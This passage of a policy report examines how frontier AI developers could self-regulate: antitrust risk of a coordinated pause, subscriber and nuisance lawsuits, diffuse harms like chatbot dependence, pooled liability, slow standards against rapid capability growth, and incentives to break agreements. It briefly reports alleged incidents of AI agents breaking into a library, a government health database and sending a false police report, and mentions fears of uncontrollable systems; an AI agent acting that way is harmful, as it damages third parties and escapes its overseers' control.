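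Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek a deal with authoritarian countries. The first step needs no agreement between rivals, and Anthropic took it alone. The law treats the two parts of the second step very differently. Common standards could be legal if the companies write them well, but a limit on progress is close to a limit on output. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would need government support.

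He also wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a sensible reason to coordinate, but a plaintiff's lawyer could use the statement against the developers, because antitrust law is meant to keep companies worried about losing their customers.

Felstead (2026) shows in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the legal risk of a pause depends on how developers arrange it. The article discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers stop work on similar models, and everybody resumes once the danger is under control. The scheme carries little legal risk if each developer decides for itself whether to stop, but a court might treat a contract to stop together as illegal per se.

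In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which decides when to stop. Felstead considers this more defensible, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. Separate contracts can also still be treated as an agreement among competitors. Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers, one at a time, to keep popular toys out of discount warehouse clubs, partly by assuring each that its competitors would do the same. In 2000, an appeals court upheld a finding that the toy makers had in effect agreed with one another.

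Felstead argues that the features that make a pause work also make it easier to attack in court. Developers need firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties to trust one another, and all of these are evidence of an agreement. Similarly, a pause that covers only a few developers is easier to defend because customers still have alternatives, but it leaves other developers free to build the dangerous model.

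On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of their subscriptions. They hope to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

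The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared. This evidence seems weak. Altman said he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", but this doesn't commit OpenAI to delaying any particular model. Since a 2007 case about telephone companies, plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement rather than similar decisions. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement by senior employees, but it asked the government to support a global slowdown, and antitrust law generally protects such requests.

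Private talks could be more damaging. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing such a body before the essay appeared. Discussing tests and audits is not illegal, but the plaintiffs would want to know whether anyone also discussed release dates.

Even a weak lawsuit can make companies cautious. If 20 million subscribers paid $20 a month, and a court decided that an illegal slowdown had made a year of service worth 10% less, their losses would be $480m. American law triples this to $1.44bn, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies. A developer would have to weigh that liability against the chance of preventing a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

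### What protection could they get?

Congress has already given standards organisations some protection. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 requires courts to judge their standards work by the rule of reason. An organisation that notifies the authorities also has to pay only actual damages, rather than triple damages, if it loses a case. The law covers both writing standards and checking whether products meet them.

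An organisation qualifies under the act only if it has open procedures, a balance of interests, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. The American National Standards Institute's project on frontier risks would meet these requirements much better than a body run by three developers. The act protects the organisation rather than the companies that take part, and it doesn't cover agreements to fix prices or divide up markets. It could reduce the fear of a lawsuit over a common test, but it wouldn't make a joint slowdown legal.

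Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. A favourable letter would reassure a safety body about its tests, but wouldn't stop customers or state governments from suing. The department can also change its position. In 2020, under a new administration, it revised its favourable 2015 letter on an engineering standards body's patent policy.

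The authorities could help many companies at once by publishing guidance. In 2024, they withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into what should replace them. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, asked them to judge coordinated safety testing under the rule of reason. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) asked for the same treatment for safety standards that remain open and don't discriminate. ICLE also wants to restore the old presumption that a collaboration is lawful if its members have no more than 20% of the market. That presumption would do little for the leading AI developers, whose combined share is surely much larger.

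A statutory exemption would be the strongest protection. Congress has let the government sponsor agreements between companies in emergencies and protect the companies that follow them from antitrust liability. In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let competitors coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Officials supervised the cooperation, which made it harder for companies to use it to fix prices. Amodei's "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" could work similarly.

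OpenAI sees less need for a waiver. Its top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the three companies didn't need one to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI needn't wait for one before starting work. Amodei and OpenAI may both be right, because talking about tests needs much less legal protection than agreeing on a speed limit.

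The government has been unsympathetic. A few days after the essay, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at once, The Indian Express reported. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) described the companies' request as a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond Amodei's narrow waiver. There was some interest in Congress, though, where senators had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

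Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable if the companies would write the rules and decide whom they covered, but less so if Congress sets the limit itself. Felstead calls such a law the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal order aren't conspiring, but also the least likely in the near term. By November, Amodei was moving in this direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Developers could lobby for this law together with little legal risk, but until it passed they would still have to decide separately how fast to go.

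### How Europe differs

European Union law starts from a similar ban. It lists agreements to limit "technical development" among its examples, so Amodei's second step could be illegal there too. The main difference is that the EU treaty contains a general exception. In principle, any agreement can qualify if it brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in the market.

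Washing machine manufacturers used this exception to stop selling their least efficient models. In 1999, the European Commission approved their agreement, although it reduced choice and made some machines more expensive. The Commission estimated that the benefit to society from lower pollution was more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. An American court would have been much less likely to count that benefit in the agreement's favor.

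The Commission's 2023 guidelines are stricter than that decision suggests. Benefits to society count only to the extent that the product's customers share in them. In the bioterrorism example, if customers make up 30% of the people the rule protects, they receive $1.5bn of the $5bn benefit. With the $0.2bn from fewer faults, they gain $1.7bn, more than the $1bn they lose by waiting. If they make up only 10%, they gain $0.7bn in total, which is less than they lose, so the rule fails. A widely used chatbot would therefore be easier to restrict than a specialised model for a few laboratories, even if the specialised model were more dangerous.

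The European Commission also punishes rivals for agreeing not to do better than the law requires. In 2021, it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875m for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal standard. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. AI developers that sell in Europe would have to follow EU competition rules even if Congress exempted them from American antitrust law.

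## What happens when harm is spread thin or cannot be traced to a company?

Even if competition law let AI developers adopt any safety rule they liked, they would have little reason to write one against a harm that never hurts their business. Lawsuits, bad press, insurance and the fear of regulation can put pressure on developers much more easily when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers than when a chatbot makes millions of people slightly lonelier.

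### Four properties that weaken the pressure

People often call a harm "diffuse" without specifying whether it is spread over many people, appears years later, has many contributing causes, or is too large for the company to pay for. A harm can have several of these properties, but each affects the pressures on a company differently.

| Property | Lawsuits | Press attention | Insurance | Fear of regulation |
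|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over many people | Fail unless victims can sue as a group | Weak, because no victim has a striking story | Weak, because few people claim | Weak until somebody adds up the losses |
| Delayed | Weak, because evidence and even companies disappear | Weak until the harm appears | Weak, because insurers usually set prices a year at a time | Weak, because today's managers will have left |
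| Many causes | Fail if the product probably didn't cause any particular case | Mixed, because journalists can still blame the industry | Weak, because insurers can't tell whom to charge more | Sometimes strong, because a law needn't settle who hurt whom |
| Too large to pay for | Work only up to what the company owns | Strong, but mostly after the disaster | Fails above the insurers' limit | Strong if people believe the warnings |

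Suppose a chatbot's bad financial advice costs each of 50 million people $20. The total is $1bn, but nobody will hire a lawyer to recover $20. A class action can combine the claims if the victims were harmed in much the same way and didn't give up the right to sue together when they accepted the terms of service. Governments sometimes regulate thinly spread harms such as air pollution, but Britain passed its Clean Air Act of 1956 after a London smog had made the harm unusually visible by killing thousands of people in a short time.

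Delay makes a loss look smaller. A company that discounts future money at 10% a year should treat a $1bn judgment in 20 years as a loss of about $150m today. Its managers may give the judgment even less weight, since somebody else will be in charge by then.

When an injury has several possible causes, a developer may pay nothing for harm it caused or pay for harm it didn't cause. Courts usually require a plaintiff to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 in every 1,000 people become depressed each year anyway, and that heavy use of a chatbot raises this to 14. Nobody can tell which four cases are due to the chatbot, so the chance that it caused any particular case is 29%. Without better evidence, every plaintiff loses. With 10 million heavy users, the developer pays nothing for the 40,000 cases it caused. If the rate rose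 to 21 instead, the chance would be 52%, and the developer would have to pay for all 21 cases per 1,000 users, including the 10 it didn't cause.

A harm too large to pay for can be sudden and easy to trace. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Smaller losses can also exceed a company's cover. Insurance didn't fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5bn copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Trout adds that a company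 may take less care if it expects the government to rescue it after a disaster.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. The size of a harm affects whether the company could pay, and the other three properties help the company escape being sued. These effects favour regulation, but developers' better knowledge of their own models favours leaving decisions to them. A self-regulatory body can draw on the same knowledge, but without lawsuits its members have less reason to use it.

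Harm that can't be traced to one company could still help self-regulation, but only if the public blames someone for it. If people can't tell which of five chatbots is making users lonelier, for example, they may blame all five, which gives the developers' association more reason to act than any one developer has.

### A break-in and a slow effect

Suppose an AI agent breaks into the computers of a company that supplies hospitals. The supplier notices strange activity in its logs, and investigators trace it to a developer's account, much as they did after the Hugging Face breach. The supplier demands $3m for repair costs and lost sales. Newspapers name the developer, its insurer asks questions, and its rivals check whether their own agents could do the same. Everybody involved at least knows that something happened, though any of these steps can fail. The agent may have used a stolen account,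 for example, and the developer holds many of the records that would prove its responsibility.

Users may not recognize emotional dependence on a chatbot as a harm, because they may enjoy it. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people, most of whom probably wouldn't describe themselves as victims.

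The next step is to find out whether the chatbot caused any harm. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks, randomly assigning them to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. Those who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. However, participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may chat more. Even if a chatbot was responsible, someone who uses three of them can't tell which one caused the harm, and a court would struggle to set damages for a friendship that never formed. The developer may also earn more when customers become dependent than when they are content and cancel their subscriptions.

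The worst cases do lead to lawsuits. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in which plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a court filing that describes eight of them, five of which are about the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In a separate suit filed in May, Paul Hebert claims that OpenAI didn't respond to four suicide notifications he sent in 2025 (Tech Observer, *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*).

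Unlike people harmed by salt or alcohol, these plaintiffs have transcripts that show a jury what the chatbot told a particular person and when. The suits therefore give developers a strong reason to improve how their chatbots respond to suicidal users, but much less reason to worry about a user who has stopped calling friends.

Mass persuasion is even harder to trace. If chatbots changed the votes of 1% of 20 million users, those 200,000 votes would be enough to decide many elections. But persuaded voters usually think their new opinion is correct, and nobody could distinguish them from everyone else who changed their mind that year. The losing candidate would have very little evidence to support a complaint. The Frontier Model Forum has no workstream on dependence or persuasion because it concentrates on harms that are severe and potentially fast or irreversible.

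### What happened with alcohol and salt

Alcohol companies in many countries write their own advertising codes, which typically ban advertisements that appeal to children or link drinking with social success. Nobody can trace a teenager's car crash to one beer commercial, so the companies face little risk from individual lawsuits.

In 2013, Thomas Babor and colleagues tested whether beer advertisements followed the American beer industry's code. Fifteen public health experts rated all 289 beer advertisements shown nationally during a college basketball tournament from 1999 to 2008. Between 35% and 74% of the advertisements broke the code, depending on the version of the code and the scoring method. Public health experts may be stricter than ordinary viewers, but even 35% is high for rules that the industry wrote itself.

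Jonathan Noel, Babor and Katherine Robaina reviewed 96 publications on alcohol marketing in 2017. All 19 studies that checked advertising against a particular code found material that could harm young people. Companies had become better at obeying limits on where they advertised, yet young people's exposure had grown. An American code allowed advertising wherever no more than 30% of the audience was under the drinking age, so a company could double its advertisements without breaking the rule. The studies measured advertising rather than drinking, so they don't show how much illness or injury better codes would have prevented.

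England's experience with salt is more informative because officials measured how much salt people ate. In 2003, the Food Standards Agency set out to reduce average salt intake from 9.5g a day to 6g by 2010. After consulting the industry, it published targets for 85 types of food, according to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”*. It tracked the salt in products and tested people's urine, which contains most of the salt eaten in the past day. Between 2004 and 2011, salt fell by 57% in breakfast cereals and by 25% in sweet biscuits.

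In 2011, the government introduced the Public Health Responsibility Deal, which gave food companies more freedom to set and monitor their own targets. Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake*, used an interrupted time series to compare trends before and after the deal. Men's daily salt intake had been falling by 0.20g each year and women's by 0.12g. Under the deal, these annual reductions shrank to 0.11g and 0.07g. Over five years, the slower pace adds up to almost half a gram a day for men. Using a simulation of the population, the researchers estimated that this led to about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer by 2018.

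The slowdown is better established than its cause. The study did not compare the results with those of a similar country without the deal, and companies may already have made the easiest reductions. One expert, in comments collected by the Science Media Centre, suggested that progress had stalled partly because many consumers dislike unsalted food. The same expert doubted that salt has much to do with stomach cancer, so the cancer estimate is especially uncertain.

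In Imperial College London's *Salt rules linked to 9900 cases of cardiovascular disease*, one of the researchers calls for mandatory targets with penalties. An earlier model for England, included in *A systematic review of economic evaluations of population-based sodium reduction interventions*, estimated that mandatory limits would save 9,758 years of life over a decade, compared with 4,902 for voluntary ones. But such a model can't prove that mandatory limits work better, because its estimates depend on how much salt the researchers assume each policy will remove.

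The agency's targets before 2011 were also voluntary, and the later change was mainly in who set and monitored them. Under the earlier programme, the agency could show that a company's bread was saltier than the target, so nobody had to prove that a particular loaf had caused a particular heart attack. A self-regulatory body could do the same for AI, but it would need someone outside its membership to choose the target and measure the result. Otherwise, companies tend to promise what costs them least. Cécile Knai and colleagues, who evaluated the deal's food pledges, judged that most of the promised actions had probably been under way already.

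### Who is responsible when several parties are involved?

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes the developer that trains a model, the deployer that offers it to the public, the user, and the fine-tuner who modifies it. Suppose a start-up gives a developer's model the personality of a devoted girlfriend and sells it to a lonely man who talks to it for six hours a day. If he is harmed, the developer can say it didn't design the character, the start-up can say it didn't train the model, and both can say he could have closed the app.

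The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident costs should generally fall on whoever can prevent accidents most cheaply. Suppose the app will cause $10m of harm, which the developer could prevent for $1m or the start-up for $3m. If a court makes the developer pay 5% of the harm, or $0.5m, the developer won't spend $1m on prevention. The start-up, which must pay the other $9.5m, should then spend $3m to prevent the harm, $2m more than the developer would have needed. But if the start-up owns only $2m, it won't prevent the harm either.

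A body of developers can partly solve this through contracts. Its members could agree to require any company using their models to follow certain rules, such as checking users' ages, and could cut off those that don't. Each member should decide for itself whether to cut a company off, because a joint boycott would be legally dangerous. The threat of losing access works as long as the model runs on the developer's servers.

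The developer of an open-weight model can't take back the copies people have downloaded. Someone who adapts a copy has no agreement with the self-regulatory body and may be anonymous. A licence can forbid certain uses, but to enforce it the developer would have to find whoever is breaking it. Ansari concludes that fine-tuning removes the safeguards built into a model, although controls outside the model, such as those of the platform that runs it, can survive.

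The body could therefore make rules about whether its members release a model and what they test beforehand, but not about what other people do with it afterwards. It could reach further by recruiting the companies that host open models and those that rent out computing power. That would help with large models, but people can run a small model on a home computer without either kind of company once they have downloaded it.

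### Suing five companies over a general risk

On 12 November 2026, four American non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company in a California court, seeking to hold them responsible for a danger to everybody. The non-profits asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

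Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with incidents that have identifiable victims. The plaintiffs allege that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They argue that much worse is coming, including biological weapons and systems nobody can control, citing mostly quotations from the companies' leaders and the insurance warning in Anthropic's prospectus. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that they accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health and enjoyment.

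None of the victims of these incidents is a plaintiff. California's Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, which probably explains why the non-profits claim they had to divert resources from other work. In 2023, the state's supreme court let a doctors' association sue an insurer on a similar basis.

By asking for a court order instead of damages, the plaintiffs avoid two of the difficulties with diffuse harm. They don't have to calculate how much each company owes each victim, and it doesn't matter that no company could pay for a catastrophe. But they still have to convince a judge that the companies' conduct is unlawful and that the court should stop it.

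Courts have ruled both ways in earlier nuisance cases. California courts held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint without requiring proof of whose paint was in which house, and the companies settled for $305m in 2019. But local governments brought that case, and lead paint had already poisoned children, whereas the worst harms in the AI complaint haven't happened. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it thought legislators should decide such policy questions. A judge might feel the same about a request to freeze AI development. An order would also leave every other developer free to continue.

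Four of the five defendants were already facing the September lawsuit, in which subscribers accused them of illegally agreeing to slow down. A developer's lawyers now have to worry about both kinds of claim.

State governments may have a better chance, because an attorney general can represent many people who would never sue individually. The Florida Attorney General used this power to sue OpenAI in June. In September, the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and in October a group of eight states filed their own suits, Hindustan Times reports. OpenAI replied to Florida that it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". That position could help self-regulation, because a company that fears a court order against itself alone has good reason to want its rivals under the same rules.

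### Making diffuse harm count

An incident database is the simplest remedy. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have reported mistakes and near misses to a confidential system run by NASA, so that others can learn from them. A similar system for AI would reveal patterns among incidents too small for newspapers to cover.

However, it would miss many slow effects. Watchorn and Frederiksen, of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, note that many harms emerge indirectly or only after widespread adoption. Somebody may report a chatbot that gives a teenager instructions for self-harm, but people don't file incident reports about becoming slightly lonelier. Medicine has the same problem. Doctors connected thalidomide with birth defects because the defects were so unusual. The painkiller Vioxx increased the risk of heart attacks, which are common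 anyway, and its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a randomised trial revealed the danger.

**Common measurement** would help with these harms. Developers already test new chatbot versions on randomly chosen users. A body could require every member to ask a sample of users the same questions about sleep, friendships and mood, and to compare those who receive a new safeguard early with those who receive it later. With about 12,000 people in each group, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the earlier example, between 10 and 14 cases of depression per 1,000. A large chatbot has far more users than that, but many won't answer a survey, and those who do may not be typical.

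The body should also measure the harm itself as far as possible. A limit on conversation length would resemble the alcohol industry's limit on young audiences, because a developer could comply and still encourage people to start more conversations.

Board seats for affected groups would give somebody a reason to ask for these measurements. But people who are slightly dependent on chatbots don't have an association, and one charity on a board of developers would be outvoted on every important decision. A right to demand an investigation might help more. In Britain, approved consumer groups can make a "super-complaint" about a market, and the regulator has to reply within 90 days. Citizens Advice used this power in 2005 against the insurance that banks sold alongside loans, which was often useless to the people who bought it. The banks paid back tens of billions of pounds, although this took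 well over a decade. An AI body could give selected charities, trade unions and patient groups the same right, and be required to publish its answers.

**Pooled liability** deals with harm that nobody can trace to one company. The United States taxes oil by the barrel to finance a fund that pays to clean up spills, including those whose source nobody can find. In 1980, a California court applied similar reasoning to DES, a drug given to pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters many years later. The daughters often couldn't discover which company had made the pills, so the court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market shares.

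AI developers could pay into a fund according to how much people use their models, but this alone would do little to make them careful. If a developer with 20% of the market prevented $100m of harm, it would save only $20m, and its competitors would save the rest. To give developers more reason to be careful, the fund would have to charge less to those whose users do better on the common measurements. Trout thinks insurance would also work better if the law made one party responsible regardless of fault, since insurers could spend less time arguing about who was to blame. But if that party were always the developer, the start-up selling the artificial girlfriend would have less reason to be careful, unless the developer could charge the start-up for the risk.

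## Can shared rules keep up with fast capability change?

A body that measured the right harms in 2026 could still find its tests useless by 2028, because its members would be selling very different models. Fast progress makes rules obsolete, and it can also give members more reason to break rules that are still up to date. These problems need separate solutions, because companies can follow an outdated rule without making anyone safer, and updating a test doesn't stop them from cheating on it.

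### How long a formal standard takes

International standards are slow because national bodies vote several times, from the decision to start a project to the approval of the final draft. In May, ISO (2026) told its committees that a single, stricter time limit would replace several earlier ones from 5 October. Under the ISO/IEC (2026) directives, ISO and its sister organisation for electrical standards, the IEC, will cancel any project that does not reach the approval stage within 36 months. They can extend the limit once, by up to 12 months.

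Some projects finish before the 36-month maximum. But that period begins only when the national bodies accept the project, and a committee can spend up to 24 months on preliminary work before that. A standard could therefore take about six years from the first idea to the final vote without missing a deadline.

Deadlines also help people who want a standard to fail. In ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a long-time member of the committee on information security warns that a national body could raise side issues until a project runs out of time. The writer admits to being "somewhat cynical", but the tactic would be easy for any company with influence over its country's delegation.

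### Europe's late standards

The European Union's AI Act sets broad duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and relies on standards for the details. In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write these standards. Euronews (2025) reported that they were due by August 2025 but had slipped to 2026.

The first standard, on how a provider should manage the quality of its work, came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission still had to check that it matched the law. On 19 October, the Commission announced that it had listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports. Companies that follow the standard now have a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities will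 assume they meet the Act's quality management requirements (Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). Getting the standard listed took almost 41 months. The standard on risk management was still a draft in May 2026, when CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out to national bodies for comment.

Disagreement caused part of the delay. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) wrote in 2024 that experts had often struggled to agree on which new projects the Act required and what each should cover.

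The experts who had to agree came mostly from companies. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that academics and civil society groups may join the committee, but few do, often because they lack money or don't know about it. Smith counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status, including trade unions and a network of equality bodies (*prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*). These organisations can comment on a draft, but the national members vote on it. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

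The standards organisations have tried to work faster. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts already active on the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. If national bodies approve a draft at the consultation stage, the organisations can skip the final vote and defer any comments to the next version. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. If a consumer group found a serious gap during the consultation, it might be fixed only after companies had started using the standard.

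Companies on the committee had little reason to hurry. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, and IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* quotes a technology trade group that wanted enforcement of some of them delayed until the standards were ready. Legislators then moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, citing the late standards as one reason, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Even if nobody stalled on purpose, a committee shouldn't be able to postpone its members' duties by working slowly. The new dates are better in this respect because they will apply whether or not the standards are ready.

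Europe produced another set of rules much faster. Independent experts led the writing of a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which took nine months and involved more than a thousand participants. It was quick partly because the code leaves a lot open. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that companies choose the safeguards they consider "appropriate" and then justify their choice. This kind of rule stays useful as the technology changes, because what is appropriate can change too, but it is hard to prove that a company has broken it.

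### How far AI moves in the meantime

METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

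The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of this measure, which requires the model to succeed 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also put the doubling time at roughly four months. The table shows how much task length would grow during different rule-making processes if it doubled every four months.

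| Process | Time | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO's limit with the extension | 48 months | 12 | 4,096-fold |
| ISO's limit without it | 36 months | 9 | 512-fold |
| A yearly revision | 12 months | 3 | 8-fold |
| Europe's code of practice | 9 months | 2.25 | 4.8-fold |
| A revision every six months | 6 months | 1.5 | 2.8-fold |

If a committee started work when the best models could complete tasks that take a person one hour, it would finish 36 months later, when they could complete tasks that take 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. This result depends heavily on the doubling time, which is four months in this example. At the doubling time of about seven months that METR found for 2019 to 2025 as a whole, growth over 36 months would be 35-fold.

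These figures measure task length, not danger. A model that can do eight-hour tasks isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous as one that can do one-hour tasks. Danger might hardly change for two years, then rise suddenly when a model masters the one step that had stopped amateurs from making a weapon. The longest horizons have also become hard to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. One model had already reached that level by the spring, so nobody can say with much confidence whether the trend has continued since.

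A rule can also become obsolete because AI systems start doing a different kind of thing. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before companies widely used AI agents. The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can interrupt them, for example with a "stop" button that halts the system in a safe state. This makes sense for software that recommends which applicants to interview, but is much less useful when an agent has already sent 500 rejection letters. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes people can follow what a system is doing as it happens, which is difficult when agents work much faster than people do.

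### How a test stops being useful

Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025. The best model then solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, 14 months after its launch. (The scores aren't quite comparable, because Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43.)

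A saturated benchmark can't show whether the next model is better. If a safety body had chosen this benchmark on its release day and spent a year agreeing on a rule based on it, the rule would have been useful for about two months.

Tests for dangerous capabilities have the same weakness as FrontierMath, a mathematics test. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well isn't necessarily dangerous. An easy test is therefore reassuring only as long as models fail it, and Anthropic's models had already passed most of the company's quick tests of biological knowledge.

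A body could prepare several tests of increasing difficulty and introduce each one before models have mastered the previous one. This would work better than starting with a much harder test, from which the body might learn nothing for a year. If every model scores zero, the body can't tell whether the next one will score 2% or 60%.

### When a lead could end the contest

Even an up-to-date rule is useful only if companies follow it. Companies that expect to compete for many years have a reason to keep an agreement, because if they break it, their rivals will respond by breaking it too. The economist James Friedman showed in 1971 that this threat can keep rivals cooperating if they care enough about the future.

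Suppose two companies agree on a safety rule and, with each new model, each company decides whether to follow it. In this invented example, each earns $3bn per model if both follow the rule and $1bn if both break it. A company that breaks it alone earns $5bn on that model, but its rival then finds out, and both break the rule from then on. Breaking the rule therefore gains a company $2bn once and costs it $2bn on every later model.

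Call the payoff for breaking the rule alone T, the payoff when both comply R, and the payoff when both break it P. The weight that a company puts on the next model compared with this one is δ. If δ is 0.9, a dollar from the next model counts as 90 cents and a dollar from the one after that as 81 cents. Added together, all the later models count δ/(1 − δ) times as much as the present one. The company will keep complying if its future losses from a breach are at least as large as its immediate gain:

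(R − P) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R

This simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the numbers above, the company needs a δ of at least 2/4, or 0.5. If being the only one to break the rule earned it $9bn instead of $5bn, the required δ would rise to 6/8, or 0.75. A company with a δ of 0.9 would comply in both cases.

If each new model also brings a 30% chance that one company gets so far ahead that the contest ends, future rewards and punishments matter less. Because the next round may not happen, its effective weight falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. The future losses from a breach are then worth only about $3.4bn. That is enough to deter cheating when it pays $5bn, a gain of $2bn over complying, but not when it pays $9bn, a gain of $6bn.

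Fast progress can make cooperation harder. It makes a head start more valuable, especially if a company can use its best model to build the next one, and it gives rivals less time to respond before the lead becomes permanent. Updating shared rules more often would not change either effect.

Quick detection would help. If the rival needed two rounds to notice the breach, the cheating company would collect $5bn twice, and compliance would require δ² to be at least 0.5, or a δ of about 0.71. A δ of 0.63 would then no longer be enough, even in the easier case. Penalties would help too. When cheating pays $9bn, a fine of $2.6bn would be just enough to make the company comply, provided that the fine was certain to be imposed and the company couldn't avoid it by quitting the body.

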